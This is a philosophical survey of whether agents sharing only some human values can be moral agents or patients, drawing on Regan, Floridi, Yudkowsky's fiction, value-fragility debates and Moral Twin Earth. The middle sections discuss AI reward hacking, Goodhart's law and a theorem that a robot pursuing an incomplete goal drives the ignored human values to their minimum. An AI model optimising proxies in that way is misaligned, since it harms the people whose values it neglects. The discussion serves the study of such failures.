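# Moral Status and Moral Agency of Agents That Share Some but Not All Human Values

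## Moral agents, moral patients and the imagined cases

A *moral agent* is a being whose actions can be right or wrong and whom others can hold responsible for them. A *moral patient* is a being that others can wrong, because its interests count for their own sake. A competent adult human is both, while an infant is a patient but not yet an agent.

Philosophers developed these ideas with humans and familiar animals in mind. It is less clear how they apply to a being that values only some of what humans value, such as a creature that prizes knowledge and would die for its friends but does not value mercy at all. A *partial-overlap agent* shares some human values and lacks others, or it holds the same values but weights them differently, combines them differently or extends them to a different set of beings. ("Agent" alone means anything that pursues goals, including a chess program.) A partial-overlap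 agent might be a moral agent, a moral patient, both or neither. It might also show that the usual vocabulary lacks a term for something between full human morality and no morality at all.

### Agents, patients and status

In a passage that appears with the *Introduction to Part One* of an anthology on animal ethics, the philosopher Tom Regan writes that moral agents can bring impartial moral principles to bear on what they ought to do. They can then freely choose to act, or fail to act, "as morality, as they conceive it, requires". The phrase "as they conceive it" leaves room for a partial-overlap agent whose conception of morality is not the human one. But the requirement of impartiality may exclude some of these agents, since a being could reason carefully from principles that favor its own kind.

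A being without these abilities does no wrong, however much harm it causes. A toddler with a loaded gun is dangerous but not wicked. Regan allows that others may need to use force to stop such a being. People can still wrong the toddler, but not the gun. In Regan's own example, brutally beating a child is wrong even if the child herself can do no wrong.

Regan uses "moral patient" only for beings that are not moral agents. Most writers use it more widely, for anyone whom others can wrong, so a competent adult is both a moral agent and a moral patient in their sense.

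*Moral status* is the standing a being has as a moral patient. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if and only if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Kant thought people should avoid cruelty to animals because the habit might spread to their treatment of humans. That is a reason to be kind to a dog for the sake of humans, not for the dog's own sake, so it gives the dog no moral status. A definition in *Moral Status* adds that a being must have interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, which would explain why nobody can wrong a car.

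Whether an act wrongs a being depends partly on the moral theory. For a utilitarian, a being's moral status means that its welfare counts in the sum that decides which action is best. On non-utilitarian accounts, moral status gives others reasons to act for the being's sake. These reasons come before any such sum and can conflict with it, and anyone who ignores them wrongs that being in particular. According to the encyclopedia, utilitarians can also talk of wronging a being, but their theory does not need the idea.

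Philosophers also disagree about whether moral status comes in degrees. Some non-utilitarians think it does, and call the highest degree *full moral status*. There is a very strong presumption against killing a being with this status, experimenting on it or directly causing its suffering, and on some versions there are also strong reasons to aid it and treat it fairly. Kant and Regan recognize only one level. On the commonsense view, infants have the same full status as adults, but the encyclopedia's survey suggests that no existing theory fully explains why without giving that status to most animals too.

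*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory of moral status has to name the property that grounds it, as well as settle what status means and whether it comes in degrees. For agents that share only some human values, the choice of property probably matters most. Their values are irrelevant if status depends on the capacity to suffer, but may matter a good deal if it depends on something closer to moral reasoning.

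### How the two classes could relate

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders asked how the class of all moral agents, A, relates to the class of all moral patients, P. Their chapter *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2011), which shares its title with their 2004 article, distinguishes five logical possibilities:

1. A and P are the same class. Every moral agent is a patient and every patient is an agent.
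2. A lies inside P. Every agent is a patient, but some patients are not agents.
3. P lies inside A. Every patient is an agent, but some agents are not patients.
4. A and P overlap, and each also has members that the other lacks.
5. A and P have no members in common.

Nearly all the defenders are at the top of this list. Kant held that the classes coincide. As Regan describes Kant's view in the National Humanities Center's *The Case for Animal Rights* (2011), only beings that can apply abstract, impartial principles to their decisions share the equal right to respect. Regan puts A inside P. He gives that right to every "subject-of-a-life", roughly a being with beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of its own future and a welfare of its own, whether or not it can reason morally. (Taken literally, Regan's narrow use of "patient" would make the classes disjoint, but that is only a matter of words.)

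The utilitarian Peter Singer also counts all moral agents as moral patients. A philosopher answering a reader at AskPhilosophers explains that, for Singer, rational capacities make a being a moral agent and the capacity to suffer makes it a moral patient. Because these are different properties, an argument that a being has one does not show that it has the other.

Floridi and Sanders call it "utterly unrealistic" that nothing could be both a moral agent and a moral patient, and any competent adult is a counterexample. The two remaining ways of relating the classes require a moral agent that nobody could wrong, even in principle. The only candidate they offer is something like Aristotle's God, which affects the world but is never affected by it, and they doubt that such a being could have much to do with guiding human action.

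A less exotic candidate would be an artificial agent with goals but no feelings, which, unlike a god, people could obstruct or switch off. It would be a moral agent but not a moral patient if it had no welfare to damage and others could still rightly hold it responsible for what it did. Infants are patients but not agents, so the two classes would then overlap, as in the fourth arrangement. Philosophers dispute whether such an agent would meet either condition.

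Philosophers also disagree about how large the classes of moral agents and moral patients are. In their 2004 article, Floridi and Sanders require only that an agent respond to stimuli, be able to change its state without a stimulus, and be able to change the rules that govern those changes. They count an agent as morally good if all its actions stay within a set threshold and evil if any action crosses it. Such an agent needs no free will, mental states or responsibility, so their class of moral agents is much wider than one that requires responsibility. Floridi has also argued that every entity, considered simply as a cluster of information, has some minimal moral worth, which would make every entity a moral patient.

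### The recurring cases

A few cases, most of them imaginary, recur in this debate. Several come from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His 2008 posts on metaethics (the study of what moral words mean and whether moral claims can be true) set off long discussions on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI.

The paperclip maximizer is an imagined agent whose only terminal value (something valued for its own sake) is the number of paperclips. It may trade, keep promises and look after people, but only while doing so leads to more paperclips. It shares no terminal value with humans, which puts it at one end of the range of imagined cases.

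The Pebblesorters, from Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), care only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. A heap is correct if it has a prime number of pebbles, but the Pebblesorters judge by intuition and have never stated the rule. They argue, fight wars over large heaps and correct old errors, such as a fashion for heaps of 91 (7 times 13).

The Babyeaters are a crystalline, insect-like species in Yudkowsky's novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009). Yudkowsky says in his introductory note that he wrote it partly to illustrate points about metaethics. The Babyeaters reason, cooperate and make sacrifices for one another. They also consider it a sacred duty to eat most of their children, who are conscious and can talk.

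The storytelling wiki TV Tropes summarizes the Super Happy People, from the same story, as wanting pleasure and no pain. They hope to end suffering by altering human minds. *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, an essay on the wiki All The Tropes, points out that they have friends, create new things and make discoveries, so they have more in common with humans than their name suggests.

The human psychopath is the only one of these cases that exists. Psychopaths can usually plan and state the rules of their society, but feel little sympathy or guilt. Philosophers often have in mind a purer case of psychopathy than clinicians see in their patients.

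The last case is an alien that evolved separately but arrived at nearly human values, perhaps lacking one of them or balancing honesty and loyalty differently. Some philosophers readily accept such beings as moral agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an "intelligent Martian" in passing as an example of one.

### Four questions about one being

The 2013 LessWrong post "Population Ethics Shouldn't Be About Maximizing Utility" argued that it matters which kinds of creatures come into existence, as well as how well their lives go. A commenter asked how close to human morality is close enough. If a moral system has 20 components, the commenter wondered, is a being with 19 of them a moral being or 95% of one, and what about a being with 5?

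The trouble is that "moral being" could mean several things here, and people tend to slide between them:

- Can others rightly blame it for what it does?
- Can others wrong it?
- Is the code it lives by a morality, or just a set of strong preferences?
- Is it good that such beings exist?

The Babyeaters in *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)* are a good case for distinguishing moral patients, who can be wronged, from moral agents, who can do wrong. Their children have full-sized brains, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. If having interests is enough for moral status, the children have it, and so do the adults, who love the children they eat. A child that survived would presumably grow up to eat its own young and think this noble, but on this view eating the child now is no less wrong.

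It is harder to decide whether to blame the adults, who in many ways look like moral agents. They keep their norms even when this requires great sacrifice, and they punish parents who hide a child. They even recognize an excuse that resembles a human one. Since adopting the scientific method, they have spared large groups that went wrong by reasoning from too little data, because they consider this a reasonable mistake. But their word for "good" means "to eat children". When one human officer wonders whether the crew could convince them that they are wrong, another doubts that it works that way. Someone who thinks it is fair to blame only wrongdoers who could have seen that they were doing wrong will hesitate to blame the Babyeaters, but can still be quite certain that the children are victims.

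The Babyeaters value honor, friendship and the good of the tribe, although in the story these feelings depend on emotional mechanisms that first evolved to enforce the killing. Some readers will call their code a morality with a monstrous rule in it. Others will say that "morality" is the name for what humans are talking about, and that the Babyeaters are talking about something else. Neither interpretation settles whether the Babyeaters are to blame, because people sometimes excuse those who sincerely follow a bad code and blame many who follow no code at all.

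Answering these questions would not settle whether it is good that Babyeaters exist. Their civilization has science, literature and a long peace, which began after the science-users killed everyone who rejected science. It also lets only about one child in a hundred live. A human might think it would have been better if the species had never evolved, and also think that its living members have claims on anyone who meets them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly warns against inferring moral status from the strength of a reason to save someone. There may be far more reason to save a person from death than a rabbit simply because the person would lose more by dying, even if the two have equal status.

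These questions are easy to mix up. In the comments on a later part of the story, *Three Worlds Decide*, one reader asked why humans should care about "crystalline beasts", given that nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables. One reason not to condemn lions is that they are not moral agents and so do no wrong when they kill, but this doesn't affect whether the antelope matters.

Theories also differ on whether a being can be wronged without being open to blame. If Kant is right that only moral agents command respect, then the beings that can be wronged are the same ones that can be blamed. Babyeater adults who could not apply impartial principles could be neither blamed nor wronged, and the children's moral status would depend on whether they could apply such principles at the age when the adults eat them. For Regan, a child with beliefs, memories and a sense of its own future has a claim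 to respect whether or not the adults are moral agents.

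## How two sets of values can partly overlap

Two agents can value exactly the same things and still want very different worlds, and an agent that lacks several human values can sometimes do nearly everything a human would have wanted. Counting shared values can therefore mislead us about how close an agent is to human morality. The commenter who asked about a being with 19 of 20 moral components was counting in this way, which suggests a scale with that being near the human end and the 5-component being far from it.

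### Four kinds of difference

A *value component* is one thing an agent values for its own sake, such as happiness, knowledge or friendship. A partial-overlap agent can differ from a human in at least four ways:

1. It can lack a component, such as mercy.
2. It can give the same components different weights.
3. It can have a different *combination rule*, which is how an agent turns its components into one ranking of outcomes. If it adds them, a great deal of happiness can make up for having no friends. If it multiplies them, nothing can.
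4. It can have a different *scope*, the set of beings whose good it counts. A creature might be perfectly kind, but only to its own tribe.

People who train AI systems run into similar differences. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts flawed training goals into three types: those with the wrong weights, those with the wrong scope, and those that use a different measure to capture the same concept. An example of wrong scope is a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways, which may push congestion onto local streets. The third type has no exact counterpart in the list above, but it shows that "sharing" a component is vague, since two agents can both value happiness and mean slightly different things by it.

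The four differences also overlap. Giving a component zero weight is the same as leaving it out. Two complete egoists share a component if happiness counts as one component, but they share nothing if each person's happiness is a separate component. So "19 out of 20" has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to divide values into components.

### Nineteen components out of twenty

Suppose the list of human values is settled and contains 20 goods, with 20 units of resources to divide among them. Total human value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts allocated to each good. Each good therefore has diminishing returns, since four units of it are worth only twice as much as one. Allocating one unit to each good gives the highest total value, which is 20.

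An agent that values 19 of the goods in this way and ignores the last would spend 20/19 of a unit on each of the 19. Humans would then get 19 × √(20/19), or about 19.5, which is 97.5% of the best possible outcome. An agent that shares only five of the goods would spend four units on each, and humans would get 5 × √4 = 10, or 50%. In general, an agent that shares *n* of the 20 goods reaches √(*n*/20) of the best outcome, so even an agent that shares only one reaches 22%.

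If human value is instead the product of the goods, the best plan is still one unit of each. But the agent with 19 components leaves one good at zero, which makes the product zero. The product is also zero for the agent with five components and for a paperclip maximizer.

If value is a plain sum with no diminishing returns, every way of dividing the resources among the goods gives 20, so the agent with five components does as well as a human. Sharing five of the 20 components can thus yield 0%, 50% or 100% of the value a human would achieve, depending on how the components are combined.

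A commenter in the 2013 thread replied that a partly moral being may be "partially worth creating". The commenter assumed that all the components are equally valuable and that the whole is no greater than the sum of its parts, but conceded that both assumptions are probably false. If the second is false, the being with 19 components could be worthless rather than nearly perfect.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) suggest in *No Easy Eutopia* that the value of the future may behave like a product of several factors. They give the example of a life that goes well in every way except for chronic pain or severe depression, which may be closer to an average life than to the best ones. In their toy model, each factor is a random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, each one averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores about 0.034, while one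 at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48.

The example of chronic pain suggests that some goods depend on others, but it doesn't show that all do. A life without any interest in music can still be very good. Human values probably multiply in some cases and add in others, so which values an agent lacks may matter more than how many it lacks.

### Sharing every value and still choosing badly

Suppose humans have 30 units to divide among three goods, happiness (h), knowledge (k) and friendship (f), and they value the result at h × k × f. The best division is 10 units of each, which gives 1,000. The table shows how humans would rate the divisions that other agents would choose.

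| What the agent maximizes | How it spends the 30 units | Human value |
|---|---|---|
| h × k × f (the human rule) | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| h^1.1 × k × f | 10.6, 9.7, 9.7 | 997 |
| h⁴ × k × f | 20, 5, 5 | 500 |
| h × k × f × p, where p is paperclips | 7.5 on each of the four | 422 |
| h² + k² + f² | 30 on one good, nothing on the others | 0 |
| h × k | 15, 15, 0 | 0 |

Only the agent in the bottom row, which ignores friendship, lacks a human value. The agent that maximizes h⁴ × k × f divides its budget in the ratio 4:1:1 and loses half of what humans could have had. The agent that has every human value plus a taste for paperclips loses even more. The agent that adds squares cares about all three goods equally, but it puts its whole budget into one of them because squaring rewards concentration. By human standards, it does exactly as badly as the agent that ignores friendship.

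Counting shared values also gives the same result in both directions, even though closeness can be lopsided. The agent that ignores friendship would rate the human choice at 10 × 10 = 100, which is 44% of the 225 it could have had, but humans would rate that agent's choice at zero.

### Why ordinary choices hide the difference

An agent that maximizes √h + √k + √f, which is not in the table, would spend 10 units on each good, as a human would. Nobody could tell the two apart by watching them spend this budget.

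If friendship costs four times as much, the human still spends a third of the budget on it and gets 2.5 units, for a total value of 10 × 10 × 2.5 = 250. The agent that adds square roots spends less on friendship, buying about 0.83 units of it and 13.3 of each of the other goods, which humans would value at 148. If friendship costs a hundred times its original price, the agent's choice gives humans only about 3% of the value they would have gotten by choosing for themselves. The agent's values are the same throughout, but unusual prices reveal how they differ from human values.

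Real moral theories seem to behave this way too. Joe Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track for several stops and then split. Under nearly every moral system, giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is wrong, partly because people judge moral systems by how well they fit such cases. Alexander suggests that, taken to the extreme, utilitarianism might imply that we should fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might imply that we should spend all our time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

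Moorhouse and MacAskill make a similar point about theories of well-being. Some philosophers think well-being consists of good experiences, others think it is getting what one wants, and others add goods such as knowledge and friendship. Today, following any of these theories leads to much the same choices, because money, education and health improve well-being according to all of them. A civilization that could design new kinds of minds would have to choose between these theories. For example, it could make beings that live in constant bliss and know nothing, which would be a great success on some theories and a waste on others.

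This pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it in the training of AI systems. Early in training, a high score on an imperfect measure goes along with quality. As the system searches further for high scores, it reaches unfamiliar kinds of output where a high score no longer indicates quality.

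### The fragility argument

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape the future, it "will contain almost nothing of worth". The essay describes three minds, each of which has nearly all the human values:

- One has no sense of boredom. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time.
- One wants the feelings of making a discovery, finding love and helping a friend, but does not care whether any of these things really happen.
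- One values everything humans do except conscious experience. It makes genuine discoveries, but there is nobody there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky isn't sure that such a mind is possible.)

Yudkowsky claims that there is more than one component whose loss would be this bad, but not that this is true of every component. In the terms used above, some components multiply the rest. Consciousness is the most convincing candidate, since it is hard to see what happiness or friendship could be if nobody experienced anything. Boredom is a weaker candidate, because a universe spent repeating one wonderful experience forever may be disappointing but isn't obviously worthless.

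The wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, and a paperclip maximizer would do nothing to bring one about. This answers the obvious objection that it is parochial to want human values to shape the future, since a galaxy full of strange beings pursuing their own goals might be good. Yudkowsky agrees that it might, and says a good future would probably look strange.

The claim still doesn't fit well with *Three Worlds Collide*, because a world shaped by alien values can contain beings who matter. The Babyeaters inherited nothing from human morality, yet members of the human crew care a great deal about what happens to the Babyeaters' children.

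Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects to the word "fragile". (X-risk is existential risk, here the danger that AI destroys humanity or its future.) Yudkowsky's examples remove one component entirely, which Grace points out tells us little about smaller errors. A drawing of a face looks badly wrong without a nose, but a program that has learned from many pictures of faces rarely leaves out the nose and usually makes much smaller mistakes. Grace doubts that anyone can describe a slight difference in values that would be a disaster.

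The table somewhat supports Grace's view. When the exponent on happiness rises from 1 to 1.1, humans lose only 0.3% of the value, because small changes around the best division make little difference.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example that points the other way. An agent earns a large reward for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. Another state is useful only as a step toward the goal. If the agent comes to value that state for its own sake, even at a twentieth of the reward for the goal, its best plan on average is to stay there forever and never reach the goal. Someone who comes to enjoy saving money may similarly never spend any. With a shorter wait after the goal, the same small error might do no harm. So neither side can be right about small differences in general. The damage depends on what choices the agent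 faces as well as on how far its values are from human ones.

### When ignoring one value is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out conditions under which leaving some of a human's values out of a robot's goal always ends badly (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*). In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and would always like more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. A robot pursues a goal that depends on only some of these attributes until it can do no better.

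They first show that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the robot ignores ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and use the freed resources for something it cares about. They note that this alone need not be bad, since the lowest level might be tolerable.

Their main theorem adds two conditions. The first is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any given amount of human value, the set of feasible states that provide at least that much is compact.) Diminishing returns help satisfy this condition because each further gain in the goods the robot favors is worth less. The second condition is that some ignored attribute has a low enough minimum. For any level of human value, however terrible, if that minimum is sufficiently low, the robot will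 eventually reduce human value to that level or below, whatever method it uses to pursue its goal.

This result differs from that of the earlier agent, which shared 19 components and reached 97.5%, because goods in that example could not fall below zero. Replacing each square root with 1 − e⁻ˣ, where x is the amount of the good, keeps the diminishing returns and allows negative amounts. With a floor of zero, the agent that ignores one good still reaches 98% of the best outcome. If the ignored good can go down to −3, the agent takes it there, because that frees three units for the other 19. Total human value is then about −5.7, when it could have been 12.6.

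How bad the outcome could be depends a good deal on which value the agent lacks. An agent that doesn't care about art may leave a world without art, but one that doesn't care about suffering could do much worse, because there may be no obvious point at which suffering stops being useful to it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they tell the system to pursue only the first two. Overall value rises at first, then levels off and drops below where it started. The same happens with any other pair. Someone who judged the system by its early results would think it shared the designers' values.

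They also describe how the robot could avoid causing harm. If it leaves the attributes it ignores unchanged and values the others as the human does, every gain by its own standard is also a gain for the human. An agent that lacks a human value can therefore be harmless if it does not affect whatever that value protects. A list of the agent's values would not include this restraint, which is one more reason not to rely on such a list.

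### Humans differ in these ways too

According to the general argument for fragility, two slightly different sets of values may agree over a small range of options, but an agent with enough power searches a vastly larger range. The best option by one set may then be no better than a random one by the other. Carlsmith points out that nothing in this argument limits it to aliens or machines. He does not think it is airtight, but if it works at all, it is hard to see why it would not apply to humans.

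Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with a universe that repeats the best experience over and over, or with one where people have wonderful experiences that aren't real. These are two of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. If the friends would still hold these views after careful reflection, they are in effect paperclip maximizers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most practical questions, but at the extreme classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would settle for an empty one. Values can also differ in scope, since many people care most about their own families and communities.

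Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people would come to agree if they reflected for long enough. Without that hypothesis, a person who took the argument completely seriously could trust nobody else with the future, not even their own later self, who might have changed slightly after reading a book or falling in love. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and thinks that a great many humans would make a future far better than paperclips. Carlsmith also questions the standard of judging a being by what it would do as dictator of the universe. People have never needed identical values to live together, partly because none of them has had that much power.

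Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same fact. If humans would still disagree after reflection, "human values" covers a range of possible values, and an agent whose values fall within that range need not be worse than another human. Even one person might arrive at different values within the range, depending on how their reflection happened to go.

The 20-component question has no fixed standard, because there is no single human list of 20 components to compare a being with. A standard of closeness strict enough to rule out every partial-overlap agent would probably rule out most humans too. Yet people readily treat their neighbors as moral agents without asking how they would use a galaxy's worth of resources.

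## Whether a non-human code can be called a morality

People readily call a foreign culture's code a morality, even when they think parts of it are terrible. Whether the Babyeaters' code is also a morality depends on what words like "moral", "right" and "ought" refer to. If they refer to one particular standard, even a creature devoted to a different standard has no morality. If they refer to whatever standard plays a certain role in a creature's life, each species could have its own morality.

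### Rightness as a fixed standard

Yudkowsky takes the first view. His post *The Meaning of Right* starts with a child on the railroad tracks and a switch that would stop the train. If it is right to flip the switch, it is also right to pull a string that flips it, and to press a button that pulls the string. Rightness passes backward from a result to whatever brings it about. That result may be right because of some further result, but the chain eventually reaches something that matters for its own sake, such as the child's life.

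A simple machine could plan in this way by labeling every event that leads to the child's survival, then taking whichever available action had the label. For the machine, "should" would stand for "leads to the child living". Yudkowsky argues that for humans it stands for a much larger computation, which covers whether everyone survived, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and a great deal else. The computation also includes the arguments that would change someone's mind if they heard them. People use it every day, though nobody can write it all down.

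Yudkowsky doesn't think this makes rightness unreal. By analogy, a mind that automatically saw the remainder when a group of objects is divided by five would see a group of 17 as "2-ish". The objects have no extra physical ingredient, but it is still true that the remainder is 2, not 3.

Yudkowsky treats "right" as a function of the act alone, with the standard already built into the word. The alternative is to treat it as a function of both an act and someone whose standards we judge it by, in which case anything an alien's standards favor is right for that alien. If someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill people, he might do it, but on his view it would still be wrong, because the standard he means by "right" depends on whether anyone dies, not on what he wants.

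The Pebblesorters, the species in *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps*, think a heap of 38 should become two heaps of 19. Yudkowsky calls this "p-right", meaning that it meets the standard Pebblesorters care about. It isn't right, and the Pebblesorters don't think it is, because they aren't asking about rightness. Humans and Pebblesorters who understood each other could agree on all the facts, including that humans are better and Pebblesorters are p-better, and still want different things. Yudkowsky compares this to natural selection, which produces a great deal of suffering without believing that suffering is good.

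Hence his comment on LessWrong that "There are no alien oughts, though there are alien desires". One reader found this a curious thing to hear from the author of the Babyeaters. But Yudkowsky doesn't deny that aliens can do good. He thinks that many evolved species may do some right things, since compassion has its roots in the logic of cooperation and might be common. (He expects laughter to be rarer.)

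Several readers thought Yudkowsky's theory was relativism under another name. He replied that he treats rightness as a constant, so nothing becomes right because somebody wants it. One reader then rewrote part of his defense with "p-" in front of the moral words, and it worked just as well for a Pebblesorter. Yudkowsky accepts the symmetry. He agrees that human morality is p-arbitrary but sees no reason to care about that. The symmetry means that his theory offers no neutral reason to prefer what is right to what is p-right, though it doesn't show that any claim about rightness is false.

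He doesn't think there could be such a reason, or that people should want one. If a great light in the sky announced that pain is good and happiness bad, people would still have to decide whether to obey. One commenter objected that the trouble with such an announcement is its lack of a justification, and that an objective morality might have one.

The theory also relies on humans having enough in common. Yudkowsky sees good reason to hope that most people's values would overlap if they heard all the arguments, though he has no such hope for a paperclip maximizer. Another critic asked what would happen if even one typical person's morality turned out to be incoherent when fully worked out. "Right" would then refer to nothing, though it seems the word should still mean something.

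### Differently moral

A LessWrong commenter argued that aliens could be differently moral rather than not moral at all, and compared "morality" to "mother". Someone else's mother is still a mother. A mother is always someone's mother, and perhaps a morality is always some group's morality. Another commenter compared "morality" to "this planet", a phrase that has the same meaning wherever people say it but refers to different planets. If "morality" means something like "the criterion by which a group chooses", then humans and Babyeaters both have one.

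A defender of Yudkowsky answered that human and alien codes are more like a passenger ship and a cargo ship, which people build for different purposes and different users. This analogy doesn't help much, because both are ships, which suggests that both codes could be called moralities.

The comparison with mothers has a weakness, though. We can easily recognize other people's mothers because everyone knows what makes someone a mother, but there is no equally settled account of what makes a criterion a morality. If any criterion for choosing will do, the paperclip maximizer has a morality too, and saying so means only that it has goals. Anyone who wants to count the Babyeaters' code as a morality but not the paperclip maximizer's has to say what form or content a morality requires.

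A comment on a rerun of *The Bedrock of Morality*, another of the metaethics posts, suggests that human morality approximates objective truths about how agents achieve well-being and cooperation, much as human counting approximates truths about numbers. On this account, someone who recites "one, two, seventeen, six" as sheep go by is not counting, and a creature that cares most about prime heaps likewise "is not doing morality". An alien code could still be a morality without resembling the human one in detail, and it could be better or worse than ours. But agents can cooperate in ways that harm well-being, as the highly cooperative Babyeaters do when they work together to eat their children.

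Some commenters proposed a second word, "should2", which would relate to the aliens' minds as "should" relates to ours. The separate word could keep humans who conclude that they should respect the aliens' values from expecting the aliens to respect theirs. Should2 might not include respect for the values of others, and a human who used one word for both standards might waste a lot of time on arguments that could never persuade an alien. Another commenter thought the new word was unnecessary because everyone knows which "should" people mean when they say that the Babyeaters do what they think they should.

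People could describe the same facts with either "should2" or "p-right", but only "should2" suggests that the alien standard is a kind of should. Anyone who adopts "should2" still has to decide whether to call a paperclip maximizer's standard "should3".

A further proposal attaches every "ought" to a person or group. A group's "ought" covers whatever its members' oughts have in common, and in conversation the group is normally the speaker plus the audience. A partial-overlap agent would then share some oughts with humans and not others. A human and a Babyeater, for example, might share oughts about honor and friendship but would share none about sparing the children, so a human who told a Babyeater that it ought not to eat them would be saying something false. The same statement would be true if the human made it to a crewmate. This proposal makes it hard to see how people could be right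 when they morally criticize someone who doesn't share their standard, as they often do.

### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed a thought experiment about two peoples who use moral words in the same way but apply them to different things. They used it to argue against a form of moral realism that takes moral facts to be objective natural facts. Such realists need to explain how a word like "good" comes to refer to a natural property, and Richard Boyd had offered a theory modeled on words like "water". People talked about water long before they knew any chemistry, but the word already referred to H₂O because that was what they were responding to when they used it. On Boyd's theory, "good" likewise refers to whatever natural property causally regulates people's use of the word.

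Philosophers had already tested the theory of "water" by imagining Twin Earth, a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. When people there say that "water" is not H₂O, they don't contradict anyone on Earth, because they are talking about a different substance.

On an imaginary planet called Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" to praise, blame and make decisions, just as people do on Earth. In the version described in *Moral Twin Earth* (2011), a post on the philosopher Richard Chappell's blog, the property that regulates these practices on Earth is maximizing happiness. On the twin planet it is conformity to Kant's categorical imperative, which forbids some acts even when they would increase happiness. On Boyd's theory, "right" therefore refers to different properties on the two planets.

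Suppose an Earthling says it is right to kill one person to save five, and a Twin says it isn't. According to the theory, both claims may be true. *Moral Kombat* explains that in such cases one speaker asserts P and the other denies Q, so they don't contradict each other. Yet most people feel that the Earthling and the Twin do disagree, in a way that the two planets' chemists do not. Horgan and Timmons conclude that moral words don't work like "water". They also suspect that, whatever a naturalist says fixes the reference of "right", someone can describe a twin planet where it picks out a different property.

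Yudkowsky's theory differs from Boyd's but has the same consequence. If the Twins' moral thinking amounted to a different computation, they would mean something else by "right", so they and the Earthlings would not disagree about what is right. This is easy to accept about the Pebblesorters, who never seem to be talking about rightness, but much harder to accept about the Twins, who argue about promises and punishment in familiar ways.

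Chappell raised a related objection in comments on LessWrong. In his example, Bob opposes abortion, Jane supports it, and no further information would change either one's mind. Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that they don't really disagree. Chappell thinks this is a mistake. He says two people can share the concept of morality and still disagree forever about what is moral, because both are trying to match a standard outside themselves.

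Other commenters thought he was claiming that all intelligent beings would come to share human values. He replied that this was obviously false, and that some intelligent agents might not even have moral concepts. He meant that a radically different agent *could* have the same concepts as humans, in which case one or both would be wrong about what they had reason to do.

One commenter asked how a disagreement that nothing could resolve differs from talking past each other. Chappell can answer that in a real disagreement, at least one party has failed to match an outside standard. He accepts that if there are no such standards, there are no normative facts in his sense. His objection therefore depends on a kind of fact that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in. Yudkowsky doubts that many human disagreements are unresolvable. He may be right about most actual arguments over abortion, but this does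 not help with Bob and Jane, who by stipulation will never agree.

### Replies to the thought experiment

*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* reports that many philosophers think any naturalist theory the objection applies to is hopeless, but naturalists have several replies. The most direct is to accept that the two peoples don't disagree, which *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) notes that several critics recommend. An Earthling and a Twin who had to act together would still clash, since each would want the other to do something different. Yudkowsky likewise says of his own cases that when agents with different goals meet, they have a "game" or a "problem" and not a disagreement. Chappell grants that this accounts for a clash of desires but thinks it leaves out the clash of judgments.

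Another reply is to distrust the intuition. Daniel Muñoz describes an argument by Janice Dowell that intuitions about the moral words of Twin English have "no probative value". The argument has some force, because an English speaker's sense of what "right" means is good evidence about English, but nobody speaks Twin English. Horgan and Timmons's *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth* defends the intuition against a similar attack by Jorn Sonderholm.

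Naturalists could also say that "right" refers to what people's practices would favor if they were suitably corrected, and that every possible agent would end up with the same corrected practices. *Moral Twin Earth* raises a dilemma for this reply. If correcting a practice only means making it consistent, several different moral views will survive. If it means making the practice respond to what matters, naturalists must first say which view is correct.

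A word normally refers to whatever best fits the way people use it. *Reference magnetism* is the more ambitious idea that some properties are easier to refer to than others, so a word can refer to one of them even when it doesn't perfectly fit the word's use. If moral wrongness is such a property, Earthlings and Twins are both talking about it, and at least one people is badly mistaken about it.

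Williams (2018), in *Normative Reference Magnets*, reaches a similar result in a different way. He starts from the idea that the best interpretation of people, roughly the one that makes the most sense of their thoughts and actions, determines what they mean, and he adds assumptions about what is in fact wrong. On either account, there could be alien oughts, and the Babyeaters might be making false claims about the same thing humans have in mind.

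### Could two oughts both have authority?

Settling what "ought" refers to may not settle what anyone should do. Matti Eklund asks what would follow if a person understood two concepts like "ought". In *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, Eklund (2026) uses *normative role* for whatever distinguishes the use of words like "ought" from that of ordinary descriptive words. This role presumably includes settling deliberation and criticizing what people do. Suppose another community has a concept, ought\*, that has the same normative role as "ought" but refers to a different property. It may then be true that a person ought to kill one to save five, and also true that the person ought\* not to do so.

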